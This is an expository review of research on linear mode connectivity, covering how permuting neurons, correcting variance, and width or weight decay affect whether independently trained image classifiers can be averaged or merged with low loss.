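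Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, used activation matching to study the effect of architecture. For perceptrons trained on small images of digits or clothing, matching greatly reduced the barrier and eliminated it at large widths. Simple convolutional networks usually kept a noticeable barrier, even when wide. In the convolutional networks, but not the perceptrons, the barrier also grew with the learning rate and was highest at rates so high that training sometimes failed.

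Ainsworth and colleagues report that their methods also fail on VGG networks trained on MNIST, on the ConvNeXt classifier, and on MNIST perceptrons trained with SGD at too low a learning rate or with Adam at too high a one. Whether matching works can therefore depend on the training recipe as well as on width.

### Merging networks trained on different data

The experiments so far trained both networks on the same dataset. Ainsworth and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 so that one ResNet-20 trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second network trained on the rest. They chose this design because organisations often cannot legally combine their datasets, and weight matching needs only the trained weights.

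On the full test set, the best merged network had a lower loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It was also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Averaging the weights probably made it less confident in its mistakes, which lowers the loss without correcting any answers. A network trained on all the data and an ensemble that averaged the two networks' outputs both did better, though the ensemble needs twice the memory and computation.

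Matching similar neurons is harder when the two networks have learned different things. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, use permutations for nearly the opposite purpose. When two networks are added together, the combined weights of one layer multiply the combined outputs of the layer before. Ignoring the activation function, this gives

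(Wᴬ + Wᴮ)(zᴬ + zᴮ) = Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ + Wᴬzᴮ + Wᴮzᴬ

The first two terms are what each network would have computed alone, and the last two are interference. Weight matching is meant to make the networks so alike that the interference does no harm. The newer method reorders B's neurons to make the interference as small as possible, so that the two computations run side by side in one network.

The method solves a separate problem for each layer. The objective contains products of pairs of entries of the permutation matrix P, so each is a quadratic assignment problem, which is much harder than a linear one. The method therefore searches among matrices of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then rounds the result to a permutation.

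This method merged a perceptron trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and also merged two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on five of the ten classes. Weight matching struggled with both pairs. The method also connected networks trained on the same data at smaller widths than unaligned averaging requires, if the networks' outputs were rescaled before computing the loss. Flat loss along the line between two reordered networks therefore doesn't always mean that they have similar neurons.

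### Matched networks are still far apart

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that two networks with LMC after weight matching still don't have nearly the same weights.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in distance | Barrier at the midpoint | Barrier predicted from local curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
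| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 7.52 |

A negative barrier means that the loss at the midpoint was lower than the average loss at the endpoints. If the two weight vectors were at right angles and equally long before matching, a 7% reduction in distance would leave them at an angle of about 82 degrees. The last column shows what the barrier would be if the slope and curvature at the endpoints described the loss along the whole line between them. For three of the four networks this prediction is far too high, so the endpoints are too far apart for the approximation to hold.

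Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers by breaking each weight matrix into components. Each component turns one pattern in the layer's input into one pattern in its output, scaled by a strength called a singular value. In the hidden layers of ten independently trained networks, the strengths were almost identical. Reordering neurons can rearrange the patterns without changing the strengths, and weight matching mainly aligned the patterns of the strongest components, which have the most influence on what a layer computes. The many weak components can stay unaligned, which keeps the networks far apart in weight space but raises the barrier only a little.

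Activation matching worked in the same way. Learned matching also found orderings with a low barrier, but without aligning the strong components, presumably because it searches for a low loss at one particular midpoint.

### Can untrained networks be connected?

Ainsworth and colleagues applied their matching method to perceptrons at different stages of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found no LMC at initialisation or early in training. It appeared gradually, and they concluded that it emerges from training.

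Benzing and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They trained two perceptrons from different random initialisations, found the permutation that matched them after training, and applied it to the initial weights. With two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, the average of the two untrained networks classified clothing images significantly better than chance. Averaging more untrained networks improved accuracy further. The method did not work for convolutional networks.

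The two results are compatible because they rely on permutations found from different information. At initialisation the weights are random, so weight matching can find only accidental similarities between them. Benzing and colleagues used information from later in training. They found that relatively little training was enough to reveal a good permutation, and that they could also find one without training by using the training data to calculate which way an optimizer would move the weights.

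Untrained networks perform at chance, so the absence of a barrier between them is not very informative. The main evidence is that the midpoint performs better than either network, but some of that improvement may come from the permutation itself. Choosing one ordering of 2,048 neurons takes about 20,000 bits, and here the choice depended on the training data. Still, the experiment shows that the neurons' roles depend partly on their initial weights, since otherwise a permutation found after training would not help before training.

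### A failed search proves little

The conjecture is almost impossible to refute by experiment. Exact weight matching is NP-hard, so when an algorithm finds no good permutation, it may have missed one, as with the perturbed copies. Benzing and colleagues make this point about their narrow perceptrons. The conjecture also doesn't specify the required width, so its supporters can always respond to a failure by saying that the network was too narrow.

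Failed searches for a permutation have been misleading before. Entezari and colleagues could not lower the barrier between ResNets at all, and a year later Ainsworth and colleagues removed it completely for very wide ones. Unlike the earlier networks, however, these were trained with weight decay and data augmentation, and used layer normalization.

Still, the failure of several good algorithms is some evidence against an easily found permutation that connects networks of standard width. Weight matching can undo a random shuffle exactly, and methods that search differently or use far more computation improve on it only slightly. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation, because narrow networks are hard to match even though their training runs look just as similar as those of wide networks. Independent runs might be related by more general linear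 transformations that mix neurons.

### Two solutions that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that provably cannot be connected by reordering. The task is to classify points with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. A point is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, which compute the following.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
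|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | ReLU(1 − x₁), ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) |
| **Network B** | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(1 + x₂) | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) |

Both networks output −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), which is zero for positive points and negative for the others, so they classify every point correctly. Network A applies the cutoff to x₂ in the first layer and to x₁ in the second. Its first layer only passes x₁ along, since 1 − x₁ is never negative in the square. Network B applies the cutoff to x₁ first and then to x₂.

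Each hidden layer has two orderings, so there are four ways to reorder network B. With two of them, the midpoint network outputs −1 everywhere, so it classifies every point as negative. With the other two, it classifies a point as positive whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. In all four cases it misclassifies a quarter of the square, while the endpoints make no mistakes. Permutations only move neurons within a layer, so they cannot move a step of the computation from one layer to another. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the same construction would work in larger networks, such as two ResNets in which different layers do nothing.

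This pair doesn't contradict the conjecture, because its weights were chosen by hand and the conjecture concerns only the solutions that SGD is likely to find. It does show that the architecture alone cannot guarantee LMC after reordering. If the conjecture is true, SGD must usually avoid such pairs, but Ainsworth and colleagues leave open how.

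## What happens inside an averaged network

Matching neurons can remove the barrier between perceptrons or very wide ResNets, but deep networks of ordinary width often average badly even after matching. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) matched the neurons of two ResNet-18s by correlation, as Li and colleagues had done. Each network classified 95.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but their midpoint classified only 66.0%. For two matched ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the midpoint's accuracy was below 1%.

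When an averaged network performs poorly, either the neurons of the two original networks were poorly matched, or averaging damages even well-matched networks. Jordan and colleagues looked for such damage by measuring how neurons in averaged networks respond to different inputs.

### Variance collapse

A neuron carries information only if its output varies across inputs. Jordan and colleagues measured the variance of each neuron's output over a batch of training data and summed the variances in each layer. They divided this sum by the average of the corresponding sums in the two endpoint networks, so a ratio of 1 means the averaged network's layer varies as much as those of the original networks do on average.

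When two networks are averaged, their activations can vary much less from image to image than in the original networks, which Jordan and colleagues call variance collapse. In an averaged perceptron with 35 layers, the ratio of the averaged network's activation variance to that of the original networks fell from layer to layer and was nearly zero by the end. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold. If the activations in the last layers hardly vary, the network gives almost the same output for every image.

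A short calculation shows how the collapse starts. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer, before the activation function. All the networks receive the same input, so the neuron's value in the midpoint network is exactly the average of its values X₁ and X₂ in the two endpoints. If X₁ and X₂ both have variance s² and their correlation is ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (s² + s² + 2ρs²)/4 = s²(1 + ρ)/2

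Two neurons with identical responses (ρ = 1) keep all their variance when averaged. Typical matched neurons had a correlation of about 0.4, so they keep about 70%. Uncorrelated neurons (ρ = 0) keep half, and the collapse was indeed worse when Jordan and colleagues averaged networks without matching their neurons first.

The calculation is exact only for the first layer. Deeper neurons in the midpoint network receive inputs that averaging has already changed, so their values are no longer the average of the endpoints' values. Jordan and colleagues expect the loss of variance to compound with depth, and their measurements fit this. If every layer kept 70% of the variance that reached it, about 3% would be left after ten layers.

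A similar problem occurs in language models. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* (2026) compares simple interpolation with a merging method that uses a different kind of average. After interpolation, activations in the middle and later layers had less variance and varied in fewer independent directions.

### Restoring the variance

REPAIR, the correction that Jordan and colleagues propose, gives each neuron in the averaged network the mean and standard deviation it would have if these statistics changed at a constant rate along the line:

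mean(X_α) = (1−α)·mean(X₁) + α·mean(X₂)

std(X_α) = (1−α)·std(X₁) + α·std(X₂)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run training data through both endpoint networks and record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron.
2. Insert batch normalization layers into the averaged network, and set their scales and shifts to the target values above.
3. Run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, so that the new layers can measure its actual means and variances.
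4. Freeze these measurements and fold the inserted layers into the neighbouring weights, which restores the original architecture.

A version that takes less compute applies the first-layer formula to every layer without running the averaged network. Averaged MNIST perceptrons stayed above 90% accuracy at up to 27 layers with it, compared with up to 6 layers without a correction. This version was not enough for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the midpoint network's accuracy, in percent, with the full procedure.

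| Network and dataset | After matching | After matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

For ResNet-50, the barrier in test error fell from 76 to 20 percentage points, and it was 12.9 points at double width. Jordan and colleagues also describe the ResNet-18 result as a reduction from 16% to 1.5%, but the 16% is the barrier Singh and Jaggi had reached with a stronger matching method. The barrier between Jordan and colleagues' own matched networks was about 29.5 points before the correction.

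The barrier between matched VGG networks grew with depth from 11 to 19 layers before the REPAIR correction, but was small and nearly constant after it.

### Why the type of normalization matters

At test time, batch normalization uses stored statistics instead of the current batch's, so it applies a fixed scale and shift and cannot compensate for variance that averaging has removed. Layer normalization still rescales each example's activations, which may stop the variance loss from compounding across layers.

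Jordan and colleagues tested REPAIR on ResNet-20s with eight times the standard width. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of the midpoint between two matched networks from 90.3% to 93.2% with layer normalization and from 32.3% to 94.4% with batch normalization.

This probably explains why Ainsworth and colleagues, who used layer normalization, could connect very wide ResNets, while Singh and Jaggi could not connect theirs. However, Jordan and colleagues' ResNet-20s were slightly less accurate with layer normalization than with batch normalization (92.4% against 93.6%).

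### Is a corrected network still on the line?

After REPAIR, the network's weights are no longer the average of the endpoints' weights. Jordan and colleagues concede that the correction goes beyond strictly linear interpolation, but say it seems necessary at practical widths without layer normalization. A low loss after REPAIR therefore does not show that the loss is low on the straight line between the endpoints.

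The success of REPAIR shows that the averaged weights still contain most of what the network needs to classify images. REPAIR only rescales and shifts each neuron's activations, without using labels, so it can add little to what the network can recognize.

For a network with batch normalization after every convolution, the basic form of REPAIR amounts to recomputing the stored statistics. One can reasonably treat these statistics as measurements rather than weights, and many studies routinely recompute them, as Ainsworth and colleagues did for ResNet-50. A barrier reported for such a network may therefore already include this correction.

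### A fading signal and growing offsets

*Vanishing Feature* (Qu and Horvath, 2024) gives a different account of what goes wrong. It splits each layer's output into f(0), its value when the input is zero, and f(x) − f(0), the part that depends on the input. In a network without activation functions, all the variance comes from the input-dependent part, because f(0) is constant.

When two such networks with eight layers were trained on MNIST and averaged, the input-dependent part shrank toward zero from layer to layer. The constant part, which comes from the biases, grew and exceeded it in the last layers. The output therefore depended mostly on the biases and hardly at all on the image.

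The signal fades because positive and negative weights partly cancel when averaged, leaving smaller weights. If each of the eight matrices shrinks to 0.7 times its size, the signal falls to 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of its original strength. A bias in the last layer does not pass through the earlier matrices, so it keeps much more of its influence. When Qu and Horvath scaled the signal back up by the ratio of the original weight sizes to the averaged ones, the problem became less severe.

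Residual connections, which carry a signal past the shrunken matrices, also made averaged linear networks more accurate. Qu and Horvath then developed a merging strategy that focuses on preserving early-layer features. VGG-16s merged this way outperformed the originals on CIFAR-10 without further training.

### When every layer outputs an average

The signal does not fade in this way in every averaged network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that when two networks have LMC, nearly every layer of a network between them outputs a blend of what the same layer outputs in the endpoints:

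c·f_ℓ(θ(α)) = (1−α)·f_ℓ(θ₁) + α·f_ℓ(θ₂)

where f_ℓ(θ) is the output of layer ℓ in the network with weights θ, and c is a positive scaling factor. Zhou and colleagues call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. They usually found c to be close to 1. Averaging then reduces the variance only once, by the factor (1 + ρ)/2 for that layer's own neurons, and the losses do not compound.

The experiments covered perceptrons, VGG-16s and ResNets, using both forked copies and independently trained networks with matched neurons. The matched ResNets had 32 times the standard width. For each test image, the interpolated network's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as a blend of the two endpoint networks' activations. This result was not trivial, because the endpoints' activations differed clearly from each other. The directions did not agree for independently trained networks without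 matching.

The property implies low error on the line between the two networks. If both endpoints give the correct class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. A network on the line can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one endpoint is wrong, so if each endpoint's error is at most ε, the error on the line is at most 2ε.

Zhou and colleagues proved that two conditions are sufficient for the property. Let Wᴬ and Wᴮ be the two networks' weight matrices for a layer, and zᴬ and zᴮ its inputs in each network. If the layer before already outputs the average, the midpoint network computes the same four terms as when two networks are added together, divided by four:

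¼(Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ + Wᴬzᴮ + Wᴮzᴬ)

The condition they call commutativity is that the two cross terms add up to the same vector as the other two terms:

Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ = Wᴬzᴮ + Wᴮzᴬ

The midpoint network then computes ½(Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ), the average of the two layers' separate outputs before ReLU. The other condition, weak additivity, is that applying ReLU to this average gives the same result as averaging after ReLU. This does not hold for arbitrary vectors, but it nearly held for the connected networks.

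Commutativity can also be written as (Wᴬ − Wᴮ)(zᴬ − zᴮ) = 0. This helps explain why matching works, since weight matching makes the first factor small and activation matching makes the second one small. Neither factor has to be zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the product was negligible even when the weights and activations differed considerably, which fits the finding that matched networks remain far apart in weight space. They left open whether one can search directly for a permutation that makes the product small, which is a quadratic assignment problem.

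They also did not explain why training produces networks that satisfy the two conditions. Their experiments cover only image classification.

### A small gain near the endpoints

If the layerwise property held exactly at the output, the output scores of a network a tenth of the way from A to B would be 90% of A's plus 10% of B's. Averaging two networks' scores usually improves accuracy, so this could explain the small gain in test accuracy that Kiss and colleagues found near the endpoints of the line.

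The 0.18 percentage point gain was for matched ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width. Kiss and colleagues measured a gain of 0.12 points at 8 times the standard width, 0.05 at 4 times, and almost none in narrower networks. The gain was larger partway through training. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy to about 75% and raised the gain to about 1.5 points.

Several simple explanations for the accuracy gain failed. Without matching, accuracy at the same points was slightly lower than at the endpoints. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so disturbing the weights slightly is not enough to improve accuracy. Adding suitable noise to A's scores did not reproduce the effect either.

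Score averaging does not fully explain it either. Near A, moving along the line changed the scores in quite a different direction from blending them with B's. For networks at 16 times the standard width, the interpolated network corrected about 60 of A's mistakes on the 10,000 test images and introduced about 40 new ones. Its corrected answers matched B's first choice on 41 images and an unrelated third network's on 39, so it was not simply copying B's answers. Kiss and colleagues suggest that B provides an informed form of regularization, but they did not test this.

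Combining the two kinds of averaging, by mixing the scores of an interpolated network with those of network B, gave 95.85% accuracy, compared with 95.79% for the usual average of two networks' scores.

### Width and depth without matching

When neurons are not matched, the barrier grows with depth and, in shallow networks, rises and then falls as width increases. It also depends on the dataset. The table gives some of Entezari and colleagues' training-data barriers for independent runs with the neurons in their original order. An averaged network that guessed at random would have a barrier of about 0.9 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

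| Network | MNIST: barrier | MNIST: test error | CIFAR-100: barrier | CIFAR-100: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 0.02 | 1.6% | 0.80 | 71.8% |
| Convolutional, two layers | 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.49 | 63.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 47.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 42.6% |

Among the shallow networks, those with lower test error also had lower barriers, but the deep networks had the lowest errors and the highest barriers. Averaging two VGG-16s produced a useless network even on MNIST, where each original network was more than 99% accurate.

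In the shallow networks, the barrier rose and then fell as width increased. This resembles double descent, in which test error rises with network size and then falls again. The barrier started to fall at smaller widths on easier datasets, and at smaller widths in perceptrons than in convolutional networks. For VGG and ResNet, it stayed at the level of random guessing at every width that Entezari and colleagues tried.

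### Very wide networks that need no matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada, Chijiwa and Kumagai widened their networks much further, trained them with strong weight decay, which Entezari and colleagues had not used, and averaged independent runs without reordering any neurons. The table compares the resulting midpoint barriers with those after weight matching. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points, and widths are multiples of the standard one (512 neurons per hidden layer for the perceptrons).

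| Network and dataset | Width | No matching: accuracy, loss | Weight matching: accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 16× | 0.5, 0.013 | 0.0, −0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5, 0.056 | 4.9, 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3, 0.066 | 7.0, 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7, 0.087 | 5.1, 0.173 |

Matching made the barrier larger in three of the four cases, although the results varied considerably between pairs of networks. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging made little difference at these widths. For CIFAR-100, too, the barriers shrank and eventually disappeared as the networks became wider.

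The loss barriers in the table include a correction. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the network's confidence but not which class it chooses. The researchers chose this number, the inverse softmax temperature, using 20% of the test images and calculated the loss on the other 80%. Without this adjustment, a loss barrier remained even in very wide networks. The adjustment doesn't affect the accuracy results, but the researchers did recompute the batch normalization statistics for VGG and ResNet.

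### Why the averaged outputs shrink

The need for a temperature adjustment follows from the way these networks combine. The researchers call the pattern layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. If λ is the share of network A in the average, so that the weights are λθᴬ + (1−λ)θᴮ, then the output of layer ℓ is

f_ℓ(λθᴬ + (1−λ)θᴮ) = λ^ℓ·f_ℓ(θᴬ) + (1−λ)^ℓ·f_ℓ(θᴮ)

At the midpoint, each layer halves the contribution of both networks. In a network with four layers, the outputs are

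- layer 1: 1/2 of the sum of A's and B's outputs
- layer 2: 1/4 of the sum
- layer 3: 1/8 of the sum
- layer 4: 1/16 of the sum, which is 1/8 of their average.

The midpoint network therefore chooses the same class as an ensemble that averages the two networks' logits, but with much less confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the ensemble's logit for the correct class is 4 higher than for the other. The correct class gets a probability of 98%, and the loss is 0.02. In the midpoint network, the difference is only 0.5, so the probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. Multiplying the midpoint network's logits by 8 brings the loss back to 0.02.

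As λ moves away from the midpoint, the network with the larger share quickly comes to make up most of the mixture. In the four-layer network with λ = 0.6, A has a weight of 0.6⁴ = 0.130 and B has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.026, so A contributes 84% of the mixture. With λ = 0.9, A contributes more than 99.9%.

The researchers tested the pattern at the midpoint. In the widest networks, the midpoint's final outputs pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the endpoints' outputs. In the perceptrons, the activations also shrank exponentially with depth, as the formula predicts. They did not in VGG and ResNet, presumably because batch normalization restored their size.

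### Two networks side by side

This pattern comes from a condition called reciprocal orthogonality:

Wᴬzᴮ = 0 and Wᴮzᴬ = 0

Each network's weights map the other network's activations to zero, so the cross terms in the expansion above disappear. This leaves ¼(Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ) in the second layer, and each later layer contributes another factor of ½. Combined with weak additivity, this gives the exponential formula if biases are ignored.

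Reciprocal orthogonality and commutativity are nearly opposite conditions. Two identical networks satisfy commutativity but not reciprocal orthogonality, because Wᴬzᴮ equals Wᴬzᴬ, which is not zero. Matched networks and forked copies average well because they are similar in the relevant respects, whereas very wide networks average well without matching because they hardly interact, so the averaged network runs both computations side by side. The researchers confirmed that commutativity fails in every layer after the first in their unmatched networks.

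A flat loss surface, where large changes to the weights do little harm, does not seem enough to explain how averaged wide networks behave. Moving a wide network in a random direction, by the distance between two trained networks, hardly affected its accuracy. But it also left the network's activations nearly unchanged, while the activations of two independently trained networks differ. Flatness alone would also not explain why the averaged network needs a temperature adjustment.

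### Low-rank weights and weight decay

Two wide networks can avoid interfering when averaged because their weight matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it responds to. The effective rank of trained weights grows more slowly than the network's width, so in wider networks each matrix responds to a smaller share of the possible directions.

Suppose a matrix responds to 50 directions. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random vector has on average 50/512, or about 10%, of its squared length in those directions. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the share is 0.6%. Real activations are not random vectors, but the response of one network's weights to the other's activations also fell with width in the researchers' measurements.

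Low rank also helps with weak additivity. In wide networks, most neurons had values close to zero before ReLU, and the few active neurons in one network were mostly different from those in the other. If only one of two numbers is nonzero, adding them before or after ReLU gives the same result. Even without this effect, weak additivity holds approximately in high dimensions. For two random Gaussian vectors, adding before ReLU and adding after it give results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93.

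Weight decay keeps the rank low. When the researchers reduced weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers appeared between wide VGG-11s and ResNet-20s, and both conditions failed. In their appendix, however, they state that smaller weight decay gives smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks, which contradicts the main text. Sophia, an optimizer that uses curvature, also left larger barriers than the standard methods, though they did not tune its settings.

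Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, show mathematically how weight decay can prevent interference. For a linear model trained by gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay w, the weights after t steps are

θₜ = (1 − ηw)ᵗθ₀ + a weighted sum of the training inputs

Weight decay erases the random initial weights θ₀, leaving weights that respond only to directions present in the training data. If one model's training inputs are nearly orthogonal to another's, each model barely responds to the other's inputs, so adding their weights preserves both functions. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori proved similar results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and, under stricter conditions, for deep ones.

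These theorems concern networks trained on different tasks, so they don't directly cover two networks trained on the same images. But the formula suggests why the strength of weight decay matters so much. If the learning rate of 0.4 used for VGG and ResNet were held constant for 10,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.003 would shrink the initial weights to less than 0.001% of their original size, while a weight decay of 0.0001 would leave about 67%. The initial weights are random, so what remains of them responds to inputs in every direction.

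### What width contributes

Matching works better in wide networks, and width seems to help mainly by reducing the overlap between the two networks. A common explanation is instead that wider networks have more permutations, and so a better chance that one of them removes the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* undermines this explanation for very wide networks trained with strong weight decay, where almost any ordering of the neurons works, including the original one.

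The result does not contradict the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues. If networks connect without reordering, a suitable permutation trivially exists.

Ito and colleagues showed that permutations can still reduce the width needed. They chose orderings that minimize the interference between two networks. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the midpoint networks and, for comparison, the average accuracy of the two original networks. The last column gives results for the version of their method that uses activations.

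| Network and dataset | Width | Originals | No matching | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1× | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 1× | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1× | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 2× | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
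| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32× | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

With reordering, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 needed no extra width, whereas without it the network needed 16 times the standard width. A version that uses only the weights did about as well for perceptrons and VGG-11, but worse for ResNet-20. The networks in this experiment used largely the same batch normalization layers and training settings as the earlier study, so the advantage over weight matching may not carry over to networks trained with weak weight decay.

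If two networks do not interfere, adding their weights is better than averaging them, because no layer then halves the signal. The summed network's output is the sum of the two networks' logits. Ito and colleagues found that the loss, after temperature adjustment, was low throughout the triangle whose corners are network A, the reordered network B and their sum. They also merged the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on five classes each by adding their weights. The merged ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble that averaged the original networks' logits.

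## Testing the permutation explanation

Finding a permutation that connects two networks shows that a good ordering exists for that pair, but not that neuron order was the main thing separating them. If it was, one ordering per network should be enough to connect a whole collection of networks, and networks built so that their neurons cannot be swapped should connect without any reordering. Researchers have tested both predictions.

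### Weak and strong connectivity

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two claims that experiments on pairs of networks cannot tell apart:

- **Weak connectivity** means that for every pair of networks A and B, some reordering of B has LMC with A. Each pair may need a different permutation.
- **Strong connectivity** means that each network has a single permutation, and once every network is in its own new order, all pairs have LMC.

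Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity because reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them. If the permutations for A and B are P and Q, then applying P⁻¹Q to B aligns it with A without reordering A.

Weak connectivity does not imply strong connectivity. Suppose each of three networks has two neurons that detect edges in an image, at these angles:

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
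|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 90° |
| B | 30° | 120° |
| C | 60° | 150° |

An edge at 180° is the same as an edge at 0°. Suppose also that two networks have LMC if their paired neurons differ by 30°, but not if they differ by 60°. Then A and B are connected in their original order, and so are B and C. A and C are connected only if one of them swaps its neurons, which pairs 0° with 150° and 90° with 60°. Every pair can therefore be connected, but no single choice of orderings connects all three pairs, because A must have the same order as B, and B the same order as C, while A and C must have opposite orders.

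Real networks show a similar inconsistency. *Model Merging* reports an experiment that used weight matching to map network A to B, then B to C, then C back to A. The result was a reordered copy of A in a different basin from the original.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that the formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is even stronger than strong connectivity. In the conjecture, only the first network of each pair is reordered, and the same permutation must work for every partner. Read literally, this means that any two networks in the set are already connected in their original order by a path whose single bend is at a reordered copy of one of them. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this version. The theorem of Entezari and colleagues establishes only weak connectivity.

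### One permutation for a whole training run

A permutation found for two finished networks also works for earlier versions of them. Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, matched the finished networks, and applied the resulting permutation to checkpoints throughout training. The error barrier between finished networks was about 70 percentage points without the permutation, and with it the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage. Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially" connected, though the barrier is still above the 2-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues.

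The same experiments help explain why Ainsworth and colleagues found no LMC early in training. When Sharma and colleagues ran weight matching on each checkpoint, it failed before about epoch 80 of 150, even though the permutation found at the end of training worked at nearly every epoch. Weight matching seems to rely on large weights, which take time to develop. Deleting a network's smallest weights before matching did little harm, while deleting random weights made the result worse.

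Sharma and colleagues found that the permutation also works for related networks. They matched two fully trained networks, then trained new copies of each from earlier checkpoints. The original permutation aligned a copy of the first network with a copy of the second when the checkpoints came after about epoch 5, the point from which copies of a single network are linearly connected to each other.

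The same permutation also aligned the sparse subnetworks that iterative magnitude pruning produced from the two networks, and it aligned them better than matching the sparse networks directly. When the researchers took the list of weights that survived pruning in one network and applied it to the other after reordering, the second network could train to full accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without reordering, the list failed at every level of sparsity.

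These results make it unlikely that matching merely exploits a coincidence in the final weights, since the permutations it finds also work on earlier checkpoints, forked copies and pruned networks. But each permutation aligns only two training runs, so the results don't establish strong connectivity.

Whether matching succeeds also does not depend on whether forked copies stay connected. Sharma and colleagues trained VGG-16s with two recipes:

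- With a learning rate of 0.001 and no warm-up, copies forked at step 0 had LMC, but neither weight matching nor activation matching could connect independent runs.
- With a learning rate of 0.1, one epoch of warm-up and no weight decay, copies forked at step 0 had a barrier between them, but activation matching connected independent runs throughout training.

### Three or more networks

To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B. The barrier fell as they widened the networks, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and they conjecture that strong connectivity holds at sufficient width. But at the widths they tested, the barrier was much higher than when they aligned A directly with B.

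The barrier may fall with width because the order of the neurons matters less, rather than because the neurons correspond more consistently. Aligning A and B through C gave a permutation that had little in common with the direct one, and the two were no more alike in wider networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, very wide networks trained with strong weight decay had low barriers whatever the order of their neurons, so the low barriers are not evidence that the networks are reordered copies of one another.

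Ainsworth and colleagues proposed MergeMany, which aligns several networks by repeatedly picking one and aligning it with the average of the others. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, object that the average of unaligned networks may have a high loss, making it a poor target for alignment. They instead merge networks in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on.

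Franke and colleagues trained 1,600 perceptrons on CIFAR-10 and merged them in groups of four and of eight. Hierarchical merging gave higher test accuracy than MergeMany for both group sizes. The gap was larger for groups of eight, because MergeMany's accuracy fell sharply while hierarchical merging's hardly changed. Merging still lowered accuracy. Using an independent implementation of the matching code, Franke and colleagues could not reproduce the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues had reported, even for two networks.

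A hierarchically merged network is an average of all the networks in the group, with each network's units reordered once. Its accuracy therefore measures performance at the centre of the group, but not along the lines between its members.

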